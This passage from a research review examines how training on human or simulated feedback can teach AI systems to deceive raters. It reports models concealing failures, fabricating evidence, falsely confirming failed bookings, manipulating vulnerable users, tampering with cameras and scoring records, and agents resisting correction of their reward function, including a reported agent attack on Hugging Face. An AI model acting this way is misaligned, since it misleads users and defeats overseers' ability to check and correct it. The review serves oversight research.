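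Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty ambiguity, and prove exactly which reward functions the comparisons cannot rule out. Unlike a constant added to every run's reward, ambiguity can affect which policy is best. In one of their examples, some reward functions that fit the choices lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training does. The second CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and they attribute its good result to luck.

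The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though its silent log has two possible explanations. A run's return is the sum of the values of the states it passes through, and runs with unambiguous logs pass through enough of the same states to determine the value of stopping after Python. Training can then calculate the value of a quiet success from the rating of the silent log. In cases like this, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

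Outside such small examples, nobody can write down a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, and people don't think that way. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead assume that raters think in terms of features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball or whether a proof is correct. Their model also covers a rater who sees the whole proof but cannot tell whether it is valid. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater believes in after some observation. Developers would not need to know the rater's exact features if they had a richer set that translates into them in a way that fits the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models could supply such a set, but they have not tested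 this.

Other remedies give the rater more information. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing quick ratings of logs with a few slower inspections of complete runs, or letting raters question the model about what happened, though nobody has yet found a reliable way to elicit everything a model represents. *RLHS* (2025) proposes that people give feedback after seeing simulated consequences of an interaction, because they mispredict how an AI system's answer will affect them later. Delaying feedback could also help with concealment. A user who rates the installation only after trying to run a program that needs CUDA will discover the failure even if the log doesn't show it.

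### Tests with language models

Li and colleagues tested a similar situation with three small language models from the Gemma and Qwen families. The models answered questions with a search tool and had access to a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded them only for the outcome. Before training, they used the forbidden tool on fewer than 1% of questions. After training, they used it on at least 99.7% and almost never answered correctly without it.

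This shows how quickly models can learn to exploit what training doesn't check, but it is weaker evidence of concealment. The trained models passed off the forbidden answers as ordinary search results on only 5% to 15% of questions. That fits the theory of Lang and colleagues, in which hiding an action raises the reward only if the rater would otherwise see it and mark it down. Here the reward was the same whether or not the model disclosed the tool. The reward also came from task success rather than people's preferences, so experiments with human raters are a more direct test.

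Li and colleagues state that training for task success drove deception to nearly 100% in all three tasks. Their figures don't support this for the role-playing task, in which a user questions an agent about a mistake or a hidden goal. In that task, deception rose from 88% to 93% in the Gemma model but fell in both Qwen models, from 69% to 31% in the larger one.

They argue that belief models written by hand will not transfer to open-ended language, so they instead have a second model, the monitor, read the complete record of each run and point out deception. A third model checks the monitor's evidence, and each confirmed report lowers the agent's reward. When the monitor kept learning alongside the agent, use of the forbidden tool fell to zero in all three models tested as agents, and they answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without it. With a fixed monitor, two of the three still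 used the tool almost every time, and in the role-playing task deception first declined and then rose sharply as the agent found wording that the monitor missed. The method can't help with effects that no record captures.

Language-model agents also hide failures in ordinary use. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 widely used agents simple reading, writing and searching tasks in environments that limited what they could do, and found that all of them concealed failures from the user. This resembles the silent log, but the study tested the agents only after training, so it cannot show that they learned to conceal failures because raters saw only part of their work.

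Some failures go unreported because the agent was never told about them. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure, and agents that received an explicit signal reported it honestly. The agent that Lang and colleagues describe knows that the installation failed, whereas many of these agents had to infer the failure from input that didn't mention it. Researchers need to check that an agent received the error before they attribute its failure to report it to learned concealment.

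## Experiments in which models learned to mislead people

Lang and colleagues simulated agents that hid errors from raters who saw only a log, but those agents were small calculations, not language models. Three other studies trained language models on approval and measured whether the models then misled their judges. The judges were humans in one study and mainly language models playing users in the other two.

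### Wrong answers that people accepted

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference-based training improves a model's work or only people's opinion of it. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a given problem. The researchers could check both kinds of work because several readers without a time limit had already settled the right answer to each question, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

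The researchers used two small open models, Llama 2 7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for the programs. They taught each model its task from examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning. For the questions they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they imitated the way people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63).

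People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions and their programs for 250 problems. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

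| | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted as right, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. With the first reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

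The question-answering model invented evidence even before reinforcement learning, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. Sometimes the model began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. Asked about open-access publishing, it supported a wrong answer with a made-up passage full of economic statistics, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. It also selectively quoted fragments of the real passage, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked them.

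After training, the model wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators had to rely more on tests. Wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but those from after training could pass all three to five. In one example, only the later program fooled its evaluator, although it passed just 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier program passed 58.3%. The trained model also made fewer common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, which evaluators tended to check for first.

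Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible or careless evaluators could explain the results. They had already dropped such people during a practice phase, keeping 35 of 45 freelancers and 10 of 20 students. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators under the two question-answering rewards, and for 90% of those who judged programs. Evaluators also didn't try less hard when judging the model's outputs after it was trained. They used their full three minutes on answers from before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs from after training and wrote slightly more tests for them. With only ten people, though, the programming result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

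In another control experiment, the researchers rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and wrong outputs misled evaluators much less often than under the imperfect rewards. The flaws in the reward therefore contributed to the effect, which reinforcement learning alone does not explain.

They also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when its input contained a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the model in this experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) interprets this as a failure to transfer from one task to another. The model may still have had an internal representation of its errors that a different probe would have found.

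### A dispute over how the model was trained

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll present the strongest challenge to the question-answering result. They accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, but doubt that this experiment shows it happening under standard training.

Chandna and colleagues inspected the code and found that it cut the passages to a small fraction of their length before giving them to the model. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. So in most cases the model could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it because it was given no passage at all. When they repeated the original training with the Chatbot Arena reward, each resulting model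 chose a single letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, roughly chance.

This is a substantial failure to replicate, but it doesn't isolate the cause. In another run, the critics kept the new model and prompts but shortened the model's passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy again stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model learned so little about the task, but something in the new model or prompts was enough to stop the decline. Their results don't fully support their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible. They also did not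 repeat the human evaluation. A model can give fewer wrong answers and still make the remaining ones more convincing, so the new runs can't establish how often people would have accepted its mistakes.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators do not have time to check long documents either. That is a fair reason to weaken the reward model, but a poorer one for withholding most of the passage from the model that has to answer, which a developer would normally try to avoid. The evaluators in the human study also had the passage, so they had more information than the reward model that stood in for people during training. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions that the passage was shortened.

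This criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (words or fragments of words), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But most descriptions were complete, and the critics did not retrain the programming model to see whether the effect would disappear. People accepted more of the trained models' mistakes in both tasks, but it is uncertain how often a developer who gave the models adequate information would see the same effect.

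### Training on the ratings of users

Most preference-based training has used paid annotators, who judge responses to other people's requests. Developers can also use the ratings that users give to the responses they receive, which are free and plentiful. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When users rate responses, their messages contain clues about them, and a model can learn to respond to those clues.

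In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already gone through safety training, on feedback from users simulated by language models in four settings. In each round, the users talked with the model and gave its responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the approved responses more likely and the others less likely.

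In two of the experiments, users made their wishes or opinions plain. In one, users in therapy-like conversations described urges to use drugs, commit violence or steal, and approved when the model encouraged them. The model learned to encourage these urges, sometimes with practical advice. In the other, users revealed their own views when asking political questions, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

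In the other two settings, the model influenced what users believed or did. In one, users asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users tended to give lower ratings to responses that mentioned the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details as if nothing had failed, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In the other, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users tried it.

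These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had started out almost entirely harmless in three of the four settings. The therapy simulation assumed that every user wanted encouragement, which Williams and colleagues considered unrealistic, so they divided the users into two groups. Users whose background suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest came across as independent and rewarded good advice.

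Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the backgrounds did not describe anyone as gullible, so it could detect other differences between users. Training rewarded one kind of response to some cues and another kind to the rest, so the model earned the most reward by learning both.

Standard tests missed the problem because they did not contain the cues that set off the behaviour. The researchers ran the trained models on a benchmark for toxic language and on two of the sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues. Scores often barely changed, even for models whose users had all rewarded harmful responses. For the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, the difference from the original model disappeared. A developer with access to the training conversations could look for the behaviour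 there, but an outside tester usually could not.

The model remained harmful in the therapy setting even when ordinary safety data made up 75% of its training data. But it scored better on the benchmarks, so a developer who relied on them might have thought the safety data had worked.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. This often helped, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of making them, which the screening model was more likely to miss. In the therapy and political settings, the screening model detected most of the harmful conversations, but the trained model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones it let through.

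### When claims stop following the facts

A model that falsely confirms a booking may be tracking the truth and hiding it, or the truth may no longer affect what it says. *Machine Bullshit* tried to measure the second possibility in models that largely the same team had trained as shop assistants for *RLHS*. Customers saw at most the prices of three products, while the assistant had a table of their features, with some marked as unspecified. Llama 3.1 70B played the customers and judged each conversation as soon as it ended, before learning whether the product met the customer's needs. As training on these judgements continued, customer satisfaction rose but the customers' actual outcomes got worse.

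For the test, the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. Either the product had the feature the customer wanted, or it lacked the feature, or the table did not say. They then counted how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table showed | Llama 2 7B, before and after | Llama 3 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
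| The product has the feature | 76.5% → 94.5% | 87.5% → 97.8% |
| Not specified | 22.3% → 79.1% | 20.9% → 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 18.8% → 70.9% | 11.8% → 67.9% |

To find out whether the models still registered the truth, the researchers asked them about the same feature in a multiple-choice question and took the probability of the answer as the model's belief. They compared these beliefs with the models' claims to customers:

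Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index of 0 means that a model's claims either always match its beliefs or always contradict them, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means that its claims and beliefs are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that training mainly made the models uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

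The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is reasonable but indirect, because it comes from the probabilities of the model's answers to a differently worded question rather than from its internal activity. Those answers suggest that the model could still read the table, which it had throughout, but they don't show that it used the relevant entry while reassuring the customer.

The index is also a limited measure of indifference to the truth. A seller who says yes to every question scores near 1, whether he never checks the facts or knows them and hides them. Llama 3's claims also still depended somewhat on the truth after training. It claimed the feature for 98% of products that had it and 68% of those that lacked it. GPT-4o scored 0.987 on a separate benchmark, but that test used only products and services with a known flaw. The high score may partly reflect this choice of examples,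 because if a model's beliefs hardly vary, they cannot correlate strongly with anything.

After training, an AI judge found 57.8% more paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, in the shop conversations. Paltering was associated with a loss to the customer of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, on a scale from −1 for an unsuitable purchase to 1 for the best one. The later loss was larger than the loss for unsupported claims. The labels are rough, because people who labelled the same responses agreed with each other only slightly more than by chance. The AI judge matched their majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases. On two benchmarks outside the shop, paltering rose by only 4% to 8%.

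*RLHS* provides the most useful comparison for finding the cause. It trained other assistants in the same shop, but showed the simulated customers the outcome of their purchase before asking for a judgement. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three televisions on sale had it. The assistant trained on immediate judgements said two of them did, while the one trained on later judgements said none did. With later judgements, customers' outcomes improved over training instead of getting worse.

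### Why these models misled people instead of agreeing with them

Williams and colleagues used the same starting model and training method in the booking and political settings, so these two offer the clearest contrast. In the political setting, users who have revealed an opinion reward agreement directly, and the model became more sycophantic. In the booking setting, users have no opinion for the model to agree with, but they approve if they believe that the ticket exists. They cannot see the error that would show otherwise, so the model learned to make them believe it did.

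| Setting | What the rater could not easily check | How honesty fared | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Whether the argument fitted the passage | The model usually lacked the text it needed | Convincing arguments for wrong answers |
| Programming | Cases beyond a few simple tests | Correct code was possible but difficult | Wrong programs that passed simple tests |
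| Booking | The failed booking | Users disliked hearing about the error | False confirmations and discouragement |
| Shop | The products' features | Bad news disappointed the customer | False or misleading claims about products |
| Political questions | Nothing that affected their rating | Users preferred agreement | Stronger agreement |

The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had not told the model what they thought either, so it could not win them over by agreeing. In the shop, the two failures coincide. The customer hopes that the cheapest product has a certain feature, and "yes" is both what they want to hear and a factual claim they cannot check. In ordinary conversation, users often reveal what they would like to hear, which may also be why OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which used real thumbs-up data, became known more for flattery than for lies about its work.

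A hidden fact was not enough to make models mislead people. With the whole passage available, the model trained by Chandna and colleagues earned more reward by becoming more accurate. Honesty did not earn more reward in the booking setting, where the tool always failed and users penalized the model for reporting the failure. The shop assistants became more truthful when customers gave feedback knowing what they had bought, so the timing of feedback also mattered. To target particular people, models needed clues about who would give the rating.

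Only the change in timing comes from a direct comparison within one setting. The other conditions come from studies that also differed in their models, training methods and tasks, so they are better treated as hypotheses. Researchers could test them by varying one at a time, for instance by letting half of the users see the booking error or making half of the bookings succeed.

### Simulated users, time limits and old models

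The results on user feedback depend on how realistically language models played the users. Williams and colleagues admit that one setting is unrealistic because people who try something harmful have a good experience. They reply that a few real users who reward harmful responses would be enough for the problem to arise, and the 2% experiment supports this. They add that repeatedly exposing real users to such a model would be costly and possibly unethical. But the simulated vulnerable users were also consistent in what they rewarded and fairly easy to distinguish from the others, and real ratings would be noisier.

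They also cite the human study by Wen and colleagues as support, arguing that annotators should be harder to exploit than users. This reply has lost some of its force since the problems with the question-answering experiment came to light. (Micah Carroll worked on both the user-feedback study and the later critique.)

The three-minute limit also gave evaluators very little time to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read. Wen and colleagues followed the practice of earlier experiments, and point out that visitors who rate models on public websites may spend only a minute. The limit is therefore not unusually strict for this kind of feedback, but results obtained under it provide little evidence about careful expert review. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time would have protected the evaluators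 from being misled.

All the models trained in these experiments date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues found the same harmful behaviours in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, so their results do not depend on one model. The question-answering result may depend on the model, since an attempt to replicate it with Llama 3.1 failed. A more capable model can more often earn its reward honestly, but it can also argue better for wrong answers, so neither result shows what a current frontier model would learn.

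*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) includes a small comparison of newer models, using six public versions from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. It measured "faking", in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but deliberately gives a faulty answer. Faking was slightly less common after direct preference optimisation than after instruction tuning, though the difference was well within chance. This counts against the idea that preference-based training makes models more dishonest in every respect, but the comparison didn't test whether models mislead raters who cannot check their work.

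None of the experiments proves an intent to deceive. Williams and colleagues came closest, by letting one model from the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to manipulate users for their own benefit. It rarely stated a harmful motive. The researchers had not trained the model on such reasoning, and they warn that the reasoning may justify the response rather than cause it.

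The same model treated otherwise identical users differently depending on how vulnerable they seemed. Ward and colleagues test for intent in a similar way, by considering how an agent would act if its circumstances changed. But the model could show the same pattern if it had only learned to associate certain cues with certain rewarded responses. To distinguish intent from a learned association, researchers could tell the model that a vulnerable user's rating will not count and see whether it still gives the harmful advice.

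## When a model can change what people see or want

The models in those experiments influenced people mainly through conversation and did not alter other sources of information, so a traveller who received a false booking confirmation could still ring the airline to check. An agent that controls cameras, logs or test results can alter those sources too, and an assistant that talks to the same person for months could change what that person wants.

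### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People can watch the diamond through a camera but don't understand the vault's machinery well enough to operate it. The system therefore uses a predictor to work out what the camera would show after each possible plan. People judge some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out the plan whose video the second model rates highest.

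Some plans keep the diamond on its pedestal. Others let a thief take it but leave a fake in its place, or make the camera keep showing the diamond after it is gone. The videos of these plans look the same and get the same rating, so a search for plans with good-looking videos can turn up either kind.

Developers could install more cameras or send someone to look. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider this sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a capable enough system might find plans that defeat every sensor. In the worst case, it could stop the inspector and write the inspector's report itself. They also think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

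Developers would rather ask the system what happened. If the predictor correctly expects the camera to show a diamond after a theft, it must somehow represent what happened to the camera. Developers could add a reporter, a component that answers questions using the predictor's internal state, and train it on simple cases in which people know the right answer. But this training could produce either a "direct translator," which puts what the predictor represents into human terms, or a "human simulator," which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and answers with that.

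| Is the diamond still there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person watching the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No | No |
| Someone tampers with the camera clumsily | No | No | No |
| Someone tampers with the camera undetectably | No | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary feedback compares the reporter's answer with the person's. In the first three cases, the two reporters give the same answers, so they earn the same reward. Their answers differ only in the last case, where the person would mark the honest answer wrong. Adding more cases like it would therefore teach the reporter to imitate human mistakes.

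Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. If raters make mistakes in a pattern that the agent can learn, every agent that earns the highest possible reward gives the raters' answers instead of honest ones. Even if the raters make no mistakes during training, the process may produce an agent that gives the raters' answers, as long as they would make mistakes in some situation outside training. In that case, an honest agent would earn the same reward in training, so performance alone gives no basis for preferring it.

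The second theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. Christiano, Cotra and Xu find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene. The theorem also covers only training based on judgements of behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal activity.

Better training data would help only up to a point. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then supply the correct answers. Training on those answers would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But a reporter that imitates an observer careful enough to check for every trick a human operator might think of would still get a perfect score, and it could then fail on a trick no human would think of.

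Another proposal, from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters whose answers differ between two worlds that look identical on camera, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. A human simulator would give the same answer in both. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under several levels of oversight, so that developers can later ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. But the training includes no ideal evaluator, so this too depends on how the model generalises.

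### When interference raises the reward

The vault example shows that a rater may be unable to detect tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses the separate question of whether training encourages tampering, by tracing what an agent can affect and what affects its reward. An agent has an incentive to cause an event if it can do so and the event increases the reward it observes.

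They illustrate this with an agent that is supposed to carry diamonds to a goal area on a small grid. In one version, the agent can change the settings of the program that scores it. The program mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits its user, who corrects the error. The agent earns the most by changing the settings so that both rocks and diamonds count, then collecting both. In another version, the agent can tamper with the evidence used to score it. The reward depends on what the agent's camera sees, and the agent can add fake diamonds to the picture. It earns the most by filling its view with fakes before going to the goal area.

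An agent that flatters a rater who already likes flattery exploits the existing reward without changing what the rater sees or wants. Everitt and colleagues treat this kind of exploitation as a separate problem.

One remedy for the first kind of tampering is to have the agent judge all its future plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function. But if the agent also considers how a change would alter its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect its current reward function, even a mistaken one. On the grid, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while a version that ignores this effect accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

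Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that the vault system already judges its plans by a fixed model of people's ratings. It has no reason to change that model, but it can still gain by faking what the camera shows. Everitt and colleagues also discuss a remedy for this problem, in which the agent is rewarded for what it believes about the diamond instead of what the camera shows. That works only if developers can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is the problem the reporter was supposed to solve.

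### Preferences that a system can shift

People's preferences also help determine the reward, and an AI system may be able to change them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. If a system shows him one, he rates it −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. The first two ratings cancel out, so from the third step on, a system that adds up Bob's ratings gets a higher total by showing him conspiracy theories than by leaving him alone.

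Every rating is sincere, so checking for careless or deceived raters would not reveal a problem. It is hard to decide which of Bob's preferences should count, because the original Bob would never want to see this material, even if he later came to like it, while the later Bob would always want it.

Using only a person's original preferences can also go wrong. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him believing in them and would steer him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. The researchers don't want to rule out all influence, since people use educational assistants and therapy chatbots partly in order to change.

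Recommendation systems show how this might happen without anyone planning it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes two ways a system can appear to get better at predicting what people will click on because its users have changed. It can change users' interests, for instance because people who have seen a false news story find it more believable afterwards. It can also change who uses it, as when inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away.

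### Why the length of the task matters

Bob's system must get a bad rating before it can benefit from his new preferences. Many kinds of interference also reduce reward at first, because they take time the agent could have spent on the work. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, while interference earns nothing in the first step and 0.9 in each later step. Over H steps, honest work earns 0.6 × H and interference earns 0.9 × (H − 1).

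| Steps in the task | Honest work | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

Interfering earns the agent less total reward than not interfering over one or two steps, the same over three, and more over four or more. The rewards per step are the same in every row, so the agent's incentive changes only because it has more time to make up the reward it loses by interfering.

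How soon interference yields more total reward than honest work also depends on the reward for honest work. If honest work yielded 0.8 a step, interference would not move ahead until the tenth step. If the task were impossible and honest work yielded nothing, interference would be ahead from the second step. Checks can delay this point or prevent it. With a one in five chance that someone discovers the interference and cancels its reward, the expected totals are equal after six steps instead of three. With a one in three chance, interference never catches up, however long the task is.

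Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for people who can have one of two sets of preferences and cannot return to the first once the system has moved them to the second. If the system can earn a higher average rating after the change than it ever could without it, its best policy over a long enough period is always to cause the change.

Training on single answers therefore does little to encourage tampering that would be rewarded only later. Training on long tasks or repeated contact with the same person can encourage it more, but only if early actions get credit for later rewards. A chatbot may talk to someone for a year, but if developers score each reply separately, training doesn't reward it for making the person easier to please next month. In the smoking experiment by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, encouragement early in a conversation led to better ratings later in it.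 Developers also often reward agents only for the final result of a long task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that this leaves the steps in between unconstrained.

Some influence raises a model's reward immediately, however. Raters usually judge a response after reading it, by which time a confident tone or a flattering remark may already have affected them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that RLHF for language models can reward influence in this way even when training covers only one response. Optimising over longer periods can also discourage some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which gets attention now but makes users trust a website less later. YouTube explored this approach partly to avoid clickbait.

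### Training that looks only one step ahead

If later rewards create the incentive, developers could keep them from affecting the training signal for earlier actions. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) does this by rewarding each action separately. An overseer adds a reward for how useful the action seems likely to be later, so the agent still plans ahead. The overseer estimates this without seeing how things turn out. The agent can then learn long plans that make sense to the overseer, but gains nothing from preparing a trick that only later rewards would show to be useful.

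*MONA* tested its method on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had to write tests for a programming task and then a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that almost any program would pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with the paper's method earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. In a small simulated world, an ordinary agent learned to obstruct a camera and then score twice, while the short-sighted agent scored with a single block, as the researchers intended.

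The researchers built both situations to allow and reward interference, so the results show that training can teach it, but not how often this would happen elsewhere. The method also does not fix single-step failures. Farquhar and colleagues say that it cannot cure sycophancy, and that an agent would still have an incentive to persuade its overseer that a bad action is a good one. The method may also prevent the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. They do not recommend it for current systems because they consider the risks from those systems limited.

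### What researchers have observed

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models in small worlds that other researchers had designed for simpler agents. In one of them, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can also make them all look watered without watering them. Çağatan and Zhao recorded the reward based on appearances and a hidden score for the real task. GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 on appearances and 3.4 on the real task, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 10.7 and 3.6. One version of Qwen3 scored 5.0 on both.

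Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps as "consistent with exploiting the observation channel". This caution is justified because their instructions to the models did not explain the goal or the reward, so a model could have changed the appearance of the tomatoes without intending to. In a different world, another version of Qwen3 got an excellent safety score for allowing people to interrupt it, but only because it misidentified the tile that shut it down as something to collect. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning in four worlds, which widened the gap between visible reward and hidden score. The tomato world was not one of the four, so the training results don't show that reward made models more likely to tamper with what they observed.

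A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on a security benchmark. The agents were supposed to work separately, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

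Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. This corresponds to the case in the example above where honest work earns nothing and an agent has the most to gain by interfering. The agents also expected the scorer to read the records of their work, and investigated ways to falsify those records. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the records it evaluated, all of it on a small scale. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to defeat. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and says those agents were often unreliable.

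The incident shows that current agents can work hard to influence how an automated test scores them. But it arose in a security evaluation, where breaking into software was part of the assignment and a program, not a person, gave the score. It therefore doesn't show an effect of preference-based training. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to determine, among other things, whether particular reinforcement learning runs had encouraged the behaviour.

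## How the severity of the failures compares

Any ranking of these failures by severity depends on what it measures. If the measure is how dangerous the behavior sounds, an agent that falsifies its own test records ranks above a chatbot that praises a weak poem. Counting the people affected could reverse that order, because unearned praise can reach millions of people and one falsified record may harm nobody.

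### Criteria for severity

The table compares four failures by how much harm a single case does, how often the failure occurs, whether the person affected can notice it, how further feedback affects it, whether people can undo the harm, and whether it makes other faults harder for them to find.

| | Sycophancy | Deception | Tampering | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in one case | Usually small, sometimes severe | Depends on what the false belief leads people to do | Depends on the decisions that rest on the altered source | Could be very large |
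| Frequency | Common in tests of assistants | Common in tests where honesty earns less reward | Seen mostly in constructed tests | Disputed |
| Can the person notice? | Often, with a second opinion | Yes, with access to the facts | Only with a source the model hasn't altered | Hardly, while the model behaves well |
| Effect of more feedback | Corrects it if raters value correction, otherwise strengthens it | Strengthens it if raters still lack the facts | Strengthens it if raters rely on the altered source | May teach the model to hide its aims better |
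| Can people undo the harm? | Often | Often, once they learn the facts | Less easily, because the true record may be gone | Perhaps not, if the model has gained control |
| Damage to other checks | Small, unless the model flatters the people who check it | Mostly limited to what the model reports | Direct | Direct, because good test results no longer mean much |

The frequencies of these failures are hard to compare because researchers usually build tests to provoke the failure they are looking for. A rate of 30% in a sycophancy test and 7% in a tampering test would not show which failure is more common in ordinary use.

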